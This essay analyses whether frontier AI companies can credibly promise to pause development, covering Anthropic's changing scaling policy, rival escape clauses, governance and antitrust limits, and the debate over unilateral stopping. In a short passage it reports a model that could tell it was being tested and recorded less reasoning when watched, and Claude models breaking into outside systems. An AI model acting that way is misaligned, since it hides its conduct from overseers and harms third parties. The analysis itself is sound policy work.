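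Suppose keeping the promise would cost the company C. If the company breaks it, outsiders notice with probability q, and the company then loses B. A company that cares only about profit keeps its promise when qB is greater than C. For example, a pause might cost $5 billion, and a known breach might cost $8 billion in fines and lost staff and customers. If outsiders have a 50 percent chance of noticing a breach, the company expects to lose $4 billion by breaking its promise, so it doesn't pause. If they have an 80 percent chance, it expects to lose $6.4 billion, so it pauses.

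A clear trigger raises q, because the company can't plausibly deny that it has been reached. So does an outside evaluator who can publicly announce that it has. B depends on whether a court, a regulator or the company's own staff will punish it for breaking the promise. If the company can rewrite the promise a week before it falls due, B may be no more than some bad headlines.

By this test, Amodei gave a weak assurance in November when he said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He may well mean it, but only Anthropic's leaders know what they believe, so nobody else could tell whether they had broken their word.

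### OpenAI's offer to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

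If every developer sincerely held this view, enmity as Armstrong and colleagues define it would be zero, and much of the reason to race would disappear.

OpenAI does not appear to have ever used the clause. Unlike most such promises, it has a numerical trigger, but OpenAI decides for itself which projects are value-aligned and how close they are to success. The Charter provides for no outside judge and no penalty. The clause also applies only if the other project is likely to succeed before OpenAI does, and each company can believe it is ahead when the top places in the rankings change every few weeks.

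OpenAI hasn't clearly broken its promise by continuing to compete with Anthropic, which might seem an obvious candidate because it calls itself safety-conscious and its models led one prominent index for much of the autumn of 2026. A lead of a few points on an index is far from a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years. But OpenAI could probably make a similar argument at almost any point until the other project had succeeded.

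### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic tried to make a more precise promise by publishing the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy grouped required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

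| Version | What Anthropic promised or changed |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It would pause if its safeguards fell behind, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but it might lower them if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones |
| 2.1, March 2025 | It dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one |
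| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It would have to delay only in situations that depend on its rivals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | It added that it might pause in other situations too |

The exceptions in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mattered more than most readers noticed. The exception in version 1.0 covered an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 had a much broader clause, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. In return, it would admit how high the overall risk was, including from its own systems, and press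 the American government to regulate.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic said the threats ASL-3 was meant to counter mostly didn't involve the few employees capable of stealing a model. That may be right, but a company that relaxes a standard just before having to meet it gives outsiders reason to doubt the next standard too.

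### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now has two lists, one of measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and one of measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. It writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the measures on the second list.

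| What AI systems could do | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
| Help expert teams make far worse weapons | Apply those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups |
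| Sabotage work in ways that make a later catastrophe likelier | Publish what the models can do, how they tend to behave and how staff monitor them | A strong argument that they won't do this |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and assess alignment systematically | A strong argument that neither states nor insiders, including the chief executive, could misuse the models, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves |

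Anthropic expects to meet the first and third recommendations anyway, but doesn't guarantee it. It is most likely to miss the second and fourth, which cover the most dangerous models.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more information. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its view of the overall danger and its reasons for going ahead. It would also keep a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grade its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one early success. The company had given itself until January 2027 to build an internal method that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws. It reported reaching that goal in October. Anthropic had said it was moderately confident of success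 when it set the goal, so the result is better evidence that the list keeps staff working than that it makes the company accept a painful loss.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
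- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival has adopted, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. It does not necessarily promise to delay while it does this.

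Both duties to delay lapse if even one careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic then can't show that nobody will catch up soon or that every competitor is careful. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise covers the situations in which caution is easiest but not the one Anthropic is most likely to face.

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and called this mostly a clarification. A company can strongly consider pausing and then decide against it, so the addition keeps the option open but doesn't commit Anthropic to it. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

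Version 3.1 also redefined the threshold for automated research. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which comes close to meeting that second test. By then the wording had changed again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists updated thresholds for automated research and novel weapons.

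Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic wouldn't have to stop even if it had a model that fully automated AI research, as long as a careless competitor was close behind.

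### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately can't get a result they could achieve together. Version 3.0 says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

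Nine months later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run by six weeks. This suggests that it had options between an unlimited promise and none. It could, for instance, have promised to wait up to two months whenever a model crossed a threshold, whatever its rivals did. The delay doesn't refute Kaplan, though, because six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause the old policy could have required.

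Karnofsky, whose wife co-founded Anthropic, led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. He argues that the old policy had begun to do harm. The security it seemed to require for the next levels could have taken years to build, so it would have forced a pause, or something close to one, within about two years. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold meant stopping for years, staff had a strong incentive to conclude that it hadn't, and he argues that a company can describe the danger more honestly without that incentive.

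He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot yet convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out a serious weapons risk. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped at the start of the grey zone would probably look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

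Karnofsky thinks promises can be useful. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, because that work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He accepts that it might someday be right for a company to pause alone, and says he has a private document describing when. But he doubts that anyone can define those circumstances well enough in advance to commit to pausing in them.

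His point about incentives is persuasive, but it is at least as good an argument for having an outside evaluator decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, since staff may be tempted to deny it. Anthropic had no outside evaluator with full access in February, though it had METR by October. The grey zone is a harder problem, because an independent evaluator would face the same unclear evidence. That is a good reason to keep an early pause short, but a weaker reason to have no duty to pause at all.

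### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Some said Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't achieve it. thezvi reprints his complaint, along with a written exchange in which a critic objected that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the commitment from the policy's second page. Hubinger now says he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

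Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that METR's original proposal for such policies, which he helped develop in 2023, already allowed an exception if less careful developers pressed ahead. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself was consistent about this. But employees who present a document as binding can't fairly cite its caveats afterwards, at least not to people who took jobs or withheld criticism because of what they had heard.

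Habryka also thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers unworkable given the company's aims. But he argues that people who break promises should be held accountable even when breaking them is sensible. This distinction is useful because, without some penalty, a promise is only a prediction of what the company will want to do later.

thezvi largely agrees. He thanks Anthropic for admitting the change openly instead of waiting for the day it had to break the old rule, but he says the company broke promises that people had relied on, and made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He also thinks the change was larger than Anthropic suggests. The clause in version 2 let it follow a reckless rival past a threshold, while version 3.0 lets it get there first. In a second post under the same title, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action,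 not a set of commitments". He had said that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost, he would admit publicly that he had been wrong about it. A delay of six weeks may be too short to count.

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reacted badly at first when Anthropic dropped its promise, but they now think that dropping it and explaining why was better than the two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk. Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They suggest promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum level of staff for its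 safety goals, or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability.

Their suggestions are convincing because they would take little effort and outsiders could check them. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and one other officer approve most Risk Reports, and the board must approve a report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous. Anthropic promises an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, though it says it aims to get reviews more often.

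The commercial penalty for dropping the promise seems to have been small. Three months later, in May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Anthropic Files for Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Some people surely trust the company less, but not enough to visibly lower that figure. In the earlier formula, B was far below the cost of a long pause.

The old promise also never led to a pause in its two and a half years in force, yet Anthropic delayed training in November without such a promise. So the character of a company's leaders can matter more than its written policy. This is reassuring only while those leaders, or others like them, stay in charge.

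### Rivals' escape clauses

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also account for careless rivals in their policies. In its Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

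Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that some precautions do society much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on what others do. It listed no steps to take before withholding a precaution for this reason.

| Developer | What rivals have to do | What the developer may or must do |
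|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax its requirements after a public announcement |
| Google DeepMind | Fail to adopt similar measures | May decide not to adopt its own |
| Anthropic, since version 3.0 | Fall well behind, or all show strong safeguards | Must delay until its own safeguards are good enough |

OpenAI's clause has the clearest trigger, since outsiders can see a release. Only Anthropic's can also oblige the company to do more when rivals are careful. But all three companies can do less if one competitor is reckless, so the least careful developer at the frontier has a good deal of influence over everyone's standards. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than its rival doesn't help much, because being safer than a reckless company is easy.

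These clauses make sense in an assurance game, where a company wants to be careful as long as the others are. They work best if companies can check on one another. If they can't, each may suspect the others of carelessness and relax its own standards, which the others then take as confirmation of their own suspicions.

Laws can make such policies harder to ignore. GovAI notes that safety frameworks served as a basis for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Companies can also change their frameworks if they publish a justification. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, so the law doesn't necessarily hold it to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

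### Who can overrule the executives

American law doesn't require a company to maximise profit in every decision. The directors of an ordinary corporation owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but courts usually defer to their business judgment. Directors can delay a product if they believe that an accident would hurt the company in the long run. They risk legal trouble if they openly sacrifice the shareholders' interests to benefit the public. In a 2010 case, the founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist justified measures against a shareholder by saying they wanted to protect a community service from commercial pressure, and a Delaware court rejected that justification.

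A public benefit corporation has more freedom. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic is one, and describes itself as dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's main business became one in October 2025.

This form allows a company to be careful but doesn't require it. Members of the public can't sue over the balance the directors strike. Shareholders can if they together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2 percent. At Anthropic's valuation in May, 2 percent was about $19 billion. Now that the company is listed, a shareholder with $2 million worth of shares can sue. That shareholder might want more caution or less, and courts give directors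 wide discretion either way.

The power to choose directors therefore matters more than their written duties. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. If Anthropic's executives planned a model release that the trustees considered reckless, the trustees could replace those directors, and the new board could replace the executives.

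The trustees would need good information, confidence in their own judgment and a willingness to start a public fight with the founders. thezvi has little faith in the Trust, given its membership and Anthropic's record. Under version 3.0 of the safety policy, the board only has to consult the Trust before making changes. The trustees could still remove directors who ignored them, but that would be a drastic response to a disagreement over one paragraph of the policy.

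The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and held about 26 percent of the company's shares after the October 2025 reorganisation. As part of that reorganisation, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the Foundation can also stop a release. Because state officials oversee the nonprofit, they have some power to enforce those terms from outside the company.

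OpenAI's history shows that legal control may count for little in a crisis. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board had full authority to fire Sam Altman and did so, but he was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The dispute wasn't clearly about safety, and the board explained itself badly, so a better-prepared board might have won. But employees can also defeat a board that wants to delay the next model if the value of their shares depends on it.

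### What the listing changes

Anthropic's outside investors have little power to overturn a delay by voting, even if they all agree. According to IBTimes Australia, the shares sold on the Nasdaq carry one vote each, while a company controlled by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Strategic partners' shares carry almost no voting rights.

That arrangement protects the founders' decisions whether they are careful or not. Investors who wanted more safety would lose the vote too, and only the Trust could overrule the founders by replacing directors. It also depends on particular people. If fewer than three founders remain in the controlling company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. This matters to anyone who trusts Anthropic because of its founders, since a promise about AI may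 need to last longer than their careers there.

Investors can still put pressure on the company through its share price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 in the week before Amodei announced the delay. A low price makes it more expensive to raise money for chips and to pay staff in shares. Employees can also now see the value of their savings change daily, which could make them less patient with a long delay.

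The founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their Anthropic shares to charity, which reduces their personal incentive to hurry. But they would still keep nearly $30 billion at the offer price, and they may also want more money to give away.

The listing helps outsiders check on Anthropic. A listed company can be sued for misleading investors, so its safety claims now carry more legal risk than they did in a blog post. In the filing, which had about 94 pages of risk factors, Anthropic warned that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. But securities law doesn't stop a company from taking a risk that it has disclosed to investors.

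### Agreements between rivals

A company that can't bind itself alone might seek an agreement that also binds its rivals. In the United States, antitrust law could prohibit this. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them, and agreements to limit output are a classic example. An agreement to stop developing and releasing AI models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

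A company that pauses alone hasn't agreed to anything with a competitor, so it faces little risk under this law. Neither Anthropic's November delay nor OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra required anyone else's permission.

Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk grows as companies commit themselves more firmly. Their coordinated pause would work like this:

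1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and look for ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

| Version | How a pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
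| Shared auditor | Each signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | In between |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High |
| Legal requirement | A law obliges developers to stop at set thresholds | Mostly disappears |

The shared auditor is easier to defend than a formal agreement because the companies don't sign anything with one another. But if one company's model fails a test, another company still has to stop work, so a court might see the separate contracts as a single deal.

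Felstead doubts that the companies could defend a pause by arguing that it protects the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, who had banned competitive bidding, saying it would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court said that the law treats competition as good and does not let an industry decide otherwise. A judge might treat a possible AI catastrophe differently, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that chance against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

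Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Those requirements are sensible, but Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also help prove that the companies made an agreement. A vague understanding might be safer in court but would be much easier to break.

Antitrust law therefore matters most in a prisoner's dilemma, because companies would need an enforceable agreement, which is the kind most likely to be illegal. OpenAI's Charter clause might also cause legal trouble, since a promise to stop competing with a rival and help it sounds suspicious to an antitrust lawyer whatever the motive.

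Companies might achieve some joint restraint by making separate public promises. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a policy of matching the others' safeguards before going further, they could raise standards together without signing a contract. The legal risk would rise if they had worked out those policies together in private, because a court could infer an agreement from their conversations.

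Governments could make this easier. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on how competitors may collaborate, and Felstead wants them to explain when they would weigh a safety pause on its merits. Such guidance would offer only limited protection, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, since obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block training would have the same advantage and would also bind companies that made no promises.

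## Whether one careful developer should stop if others may not

As of November 2026, the governments of the United States and China had both refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A developer that thinks the race is too dangerous therefore can't count on a law to stop everyone at once. It can keep competing carefully, or stop without knowing whether anyone will follow.

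People who fear AI argued about this choice all autumn. Much of the argument was about *Against SURA*, a post by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. SURA is his abbreviation of "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his definition, which Zvi quotes in a long reply, its supporters make three demands:

- Companies that take alignment seriously should stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
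- Employees of those companies who take it seriously should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is better than its rivals.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries go on.

Alexander has nothing against pauses as such. He would most like every government to agree to one, and failing that, he would like the most worried companies to arrange one among themselves. He calls working for a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disagrees with him, and sums up Plan C like this in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026):

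1. The companies that take alignment seriously race, and widen their lead as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together. By then there may be only one of them.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI system as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Alexander thinks Plan A would be best but probably won't happen, so a large share of good futures depend on Plan C. If every careful company and researcher left the race, nobody would be left to carry out Plan C. Zvi accepts that the full version of SURA would damage Plan C, but doubts that a few more people stopping would.

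The case for continuing has five premises:

1. Rivals would go on building more powerful AI.
2. They are less careful.
3. The careful developer will stay careful and will spend its lead on safety.
4. Its presence doesn't speed up the race much.
5. Its stopping wouldn't make a general stop much more likely.

### Who would go on

If one developer stopped, some rival would almost certainly continue, at least at first. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that each week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers.

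Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in December 2022 that people were conceding this too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she listed technologies that societies had held back despite their possible value, including human cloning, gene drives and geoengineering. She also questioned whether AI was an arms race in the usual sense. If whoever builds the AI loses control of it, the winner dies with everyone else, so a developer that understood this would have no reason to race even if its rivals did.

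Her examples show that people can turn down a tempting technology, but none of the three was earning companies billions of dollars a month when people restrained it. Her point about arms races is stronger, but it would persuade only a rival that believes in the danger. An executive who expects the AI to obey still thinks the race is worth winning. Whether rivals would continue therefore depends partly on what could change their minds, and a competitor's decision to stop might do that.

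If all the American companies stopped and the Chinese ones didn't, the Chinese companies would first have to catch up. By Amodei's estimate, they are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. thezvi thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when it comes to pushing far beyond today's best models, because it is easier to follow a leader than to advance without one.

### How much safer is the careful company?

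OpenAI's release of Astra is some of the best evidence that a less careful rival could do harm. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra could tell it was in a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Anthropic looks somewhat better by comparison. Even CA23 (2026), a severe critic, credits the company in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* with models that obviously misbehave less than OpenAI's in everyday ways.

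But Claude models also broke into other organisations' systems. Every company is a poor judge of its own caution, and if five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong.

How much safer the careful company is than its rival matters more than which of them is safer. Suppose a rival's superintelligence would have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful company's would have a 35 percent chance. If the careful company won, the risk would fall by only five percentage points, and racing to win could easily add that much. If its figure were 5 percent instead, winning would lower the risk by 35 points, which would justify a good deal of extra racing.

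People disagree about how much it matters whether a careful company wins the race, mainly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Zvi is uncertain, but thinks people can reasonably put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. Existing methods may fail on more powerful systems, companies may apply them badly, and even if AI is aligned, there may be no good plan for what to do with it. Someone who puts the chance that high would see little benefit in the careful company winning, because they would expect its AI to cause a disaster too.

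### Spending a lead

A developer that is ahead can stop at a dangerous level of capability and do safety work until a rival is about to reach the same level. A three-month lead gives it at most three months for this work, and less if someone steals its weights or it insists on staying slightly ahead.

CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than one month. It infers from the company's behaviour that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause there and use its lead to work on alignment, and then build something far more powerful in the hope of using it to secure the world. Anthropic instead describes its strategy as setting an example for other companies to copy. Still, CA23's estimate of the lead is plausible, given how close OpenAI had come to Anthropic in the November rankings. Anthropic may have better models that it hasn't released, but its rivals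 may too.

If the estimate is right, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was longer than its lead. Anthropic would deserve credit for being willing to fall behind. But it would have no lead left to allow for another delay later, when its models are more dangerous, unless it raced again to rebuild one.

A month may be more useful than it sounds if AI does most of the research. According to Zvi, Alexander hopes that a patchwork of ordinary alignment methods will work long enough for AI systems to take over the research. A hundred people do about eight person-years of work in a month, and if AI made each of them ten times as productive, they would do about 80. But the company would be relying on systems it didn't yet trust, with a rival close behind, which would make mistakes harder to notice.

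Oliver Habryka, the critic who accused Anthropic of breaking its word, told Alexander that he found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months. That lead is at least six times as long as the one CA23 expects. Alexander had said that a really good version of Plan C had at least a 90 percent chance of working, but that this assumed a much better world than he expects. He puts the overall chance that AI ends in catastrophe at 25 percent, which is high for someone who defends the companies' right to continue.

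### Will it stay careful?

Plan C also depends on the careful company stopping when it is ahead. In October, Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety, each listed recent Anthropic decisions, and thezvi reprints both lists. Amodei listed choices that he says were costly and good for safety, while Calvin listed signs that Anthropic behaves like any other competitor.

| Area | Amodei's list | Calvin's list |
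|---|---|---|
| Research and computing power | Nothing | A team designing the company's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research, Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks |
| Products | Holding back Mythos, strict biology filters, no sales to companies under Chinese control | Nothing |
| Safety policy | Long public reports on its models and their risks | Dropping the promise to pause, and a weaker second framework with no binding rules on internal use |
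| Politics | Support for SB 53, for a government power to block releases and for limits on chip exports, and a public dispute with the Pentagon | The draft bill that would override some state laws, a letter to Congress that blamed break-ins on misconfiguration, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place" |

Amodei thinks his list far outweighs Calvin's. According to thezvi's summary, he calls the first row of Calvin's items ordinary business that predates his call for a slower pace, defends the changes to the safety policy as necessary flexibility, and accepts that Anthropic could have handled the political items better. thezvi believes Anthropic's sacrifices were real but suspects that in several cases other considerations left it little choice.

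The lists hardly contradict each other, because they mostly cover different things. Amodei's list describes losses to Anthropic's sales and political relations. Calvin's most serious items concern how fast the company makes its models more capable. Losing biologists as customers for the sake of safety shows that a company will give up money, but not that it will stop its own research while it is winning, which Plan C requires. The delay Amodei announced in November is better evidence, though only of a willingness to wait about six weeks.

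The comment about second place is a bad sign for Plan C. A company can use up its whole lead only by letting someone catch up, so one that believes it can't do safety from second place will want to start racing again early. But thezvi notes that Amodei later conceded, in his November essay, that a company can set a good example from second place or when tied for first. If so, Anthropic needs to be near the front but doesn't need to protect every week of its lead.

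### Does its presence speed up the race?

Amodei himself concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, so the fourth premise must be that this effect is small or that some benefit makes up for it. CA23 names two such benefits: Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and its commercial success gives it influence over policy.

A careful developer that speeds up the race even slightly can take away more time than its lead provides. Suppose dangerous AI is two years away, and that the race would run 10 percent slower without the developer. If the developer left, dangerous AI would arrive in nearly 27 months instead of 24, a gain of almost three months. According to CA23, the developer's lead would probably be less than one month. If the race slowed by only 2 percent, the gain would be about two weeks.

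These extra months from a slower race are worth less than a lead of the same length. A careful company can spend its whole lead on safety when its models are most dangerous, while the companies in control during the extra months may do nothing special with them. But governments and outside researchers can also use the extra months. Grace's readers might add that a government needs years, and that a month in one company's laboratory won't help it much.

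How much the race slows also depends on what the company does with its chips and staff. If it closes and gives up its computing contracts, its rivals will buy the chips and hire the staff. If it keeps both for alignment research and for running its existing models, the companies still racing can't use them.

In the 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought*, Alexander also objected that chips keep improving during a pause in AI training, so companies can use the better hardware to make one sudden jump when the pause ends. He thought gradual progress was safer because researchers can fix problems as they appear. This problem is less serious when only one company stops than when everyone does, because the others would keep building and progress would stay fairly gradual. The careful company might still make a jump of its own when it resumed.

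### Would anyone follow?

Anthropic argued in June that a lab pausing alone would achieve much less than labs pausing together. A commenter in the discussion *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* goes further and calls a lone pause a one-time, irreversible move with very little chance of leading to a global one. Another commenter, on the post *ai pause will likely backfire*, says that a single company's pause wouldn't be credible without assurances and would favour the least responsible developers.

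The objections that a halt would be ruinous and that it wouldn't be credible are somewhat at odds. A company that stopped its main business at enormous cost would be hard to accuse of bluffing, while a less expensive halt would be easier to reverse and therefore easier to doubt. The company therefore has to choose between halting convincingly and staying in business.

*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a short story, describes how an expensive stop might influence people. It compares the stop to a hypothetical in which the tobacco company Philip Morris halted its expansion in 1952, when a study linked heavy smoking to lung cancer. A story can't show that governments would respond, but the comparison explains why they might take notice, since companies almost never give up their main source of growth unless someone makes them.

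Individuals have already tried something similar. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, and within weeks the television journalist Anderson Cooper was asking Amodei whether he really believed that AI could kill all humans. Zvi thinks people who leave the companies and explain why obviously help raise the alarm. They do seem to get attention, but two months later the two governments still hadn't agreed to slow AI.

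The July "Pacing the Frontier" petition by employees of frontier AI companies had 1,224 signatories. Zvi reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked for tools that could be used later to set the pace of automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition.

A signatory who wants a general slowdown can consistently keep building models while waiting for Washington to act, if they believe that one resignation would achieve little because the company would hire someone else. All 1,224 signatories would be much harder to replace if they left at once. But to do that, they would have to solve the same coordination problem as their employers, since each would be risking a job and valuable shares without knowing who else would leave.

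Developers could reduce the risk of stopping alone with a conditional pledge. For example, researchers could promise to stop work on capabilities once half of their colleagues at every leading company had made the same promise. Nobody would lose anything until enough people had signed. The actual letter asked for much less, and Zvi thinks this helped it gain support, because people could sign without agreeing on when to slow down or how serious the danger is.

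Companies could make the same kind of pledge. In March, protesters planned to ask them to commit to stopping if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had informally agreed to something like this in principle, while Anthropic had expressed interest but had not explicitly committed. The pledge binds a company only if all its rivals join, so we can learn little about how careful a company is from its agreement, and more from a refusal.

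thezvi wants Amodei, who opposes a pause, to say whether he would favour an indefinite one that included everyone, and presumes that he wouldn't. That answer would be useful to other companies. If Anthropic would reject even a universal pause, a rival that stopped in the hope of bringing Anthropic along would be making a mistake.

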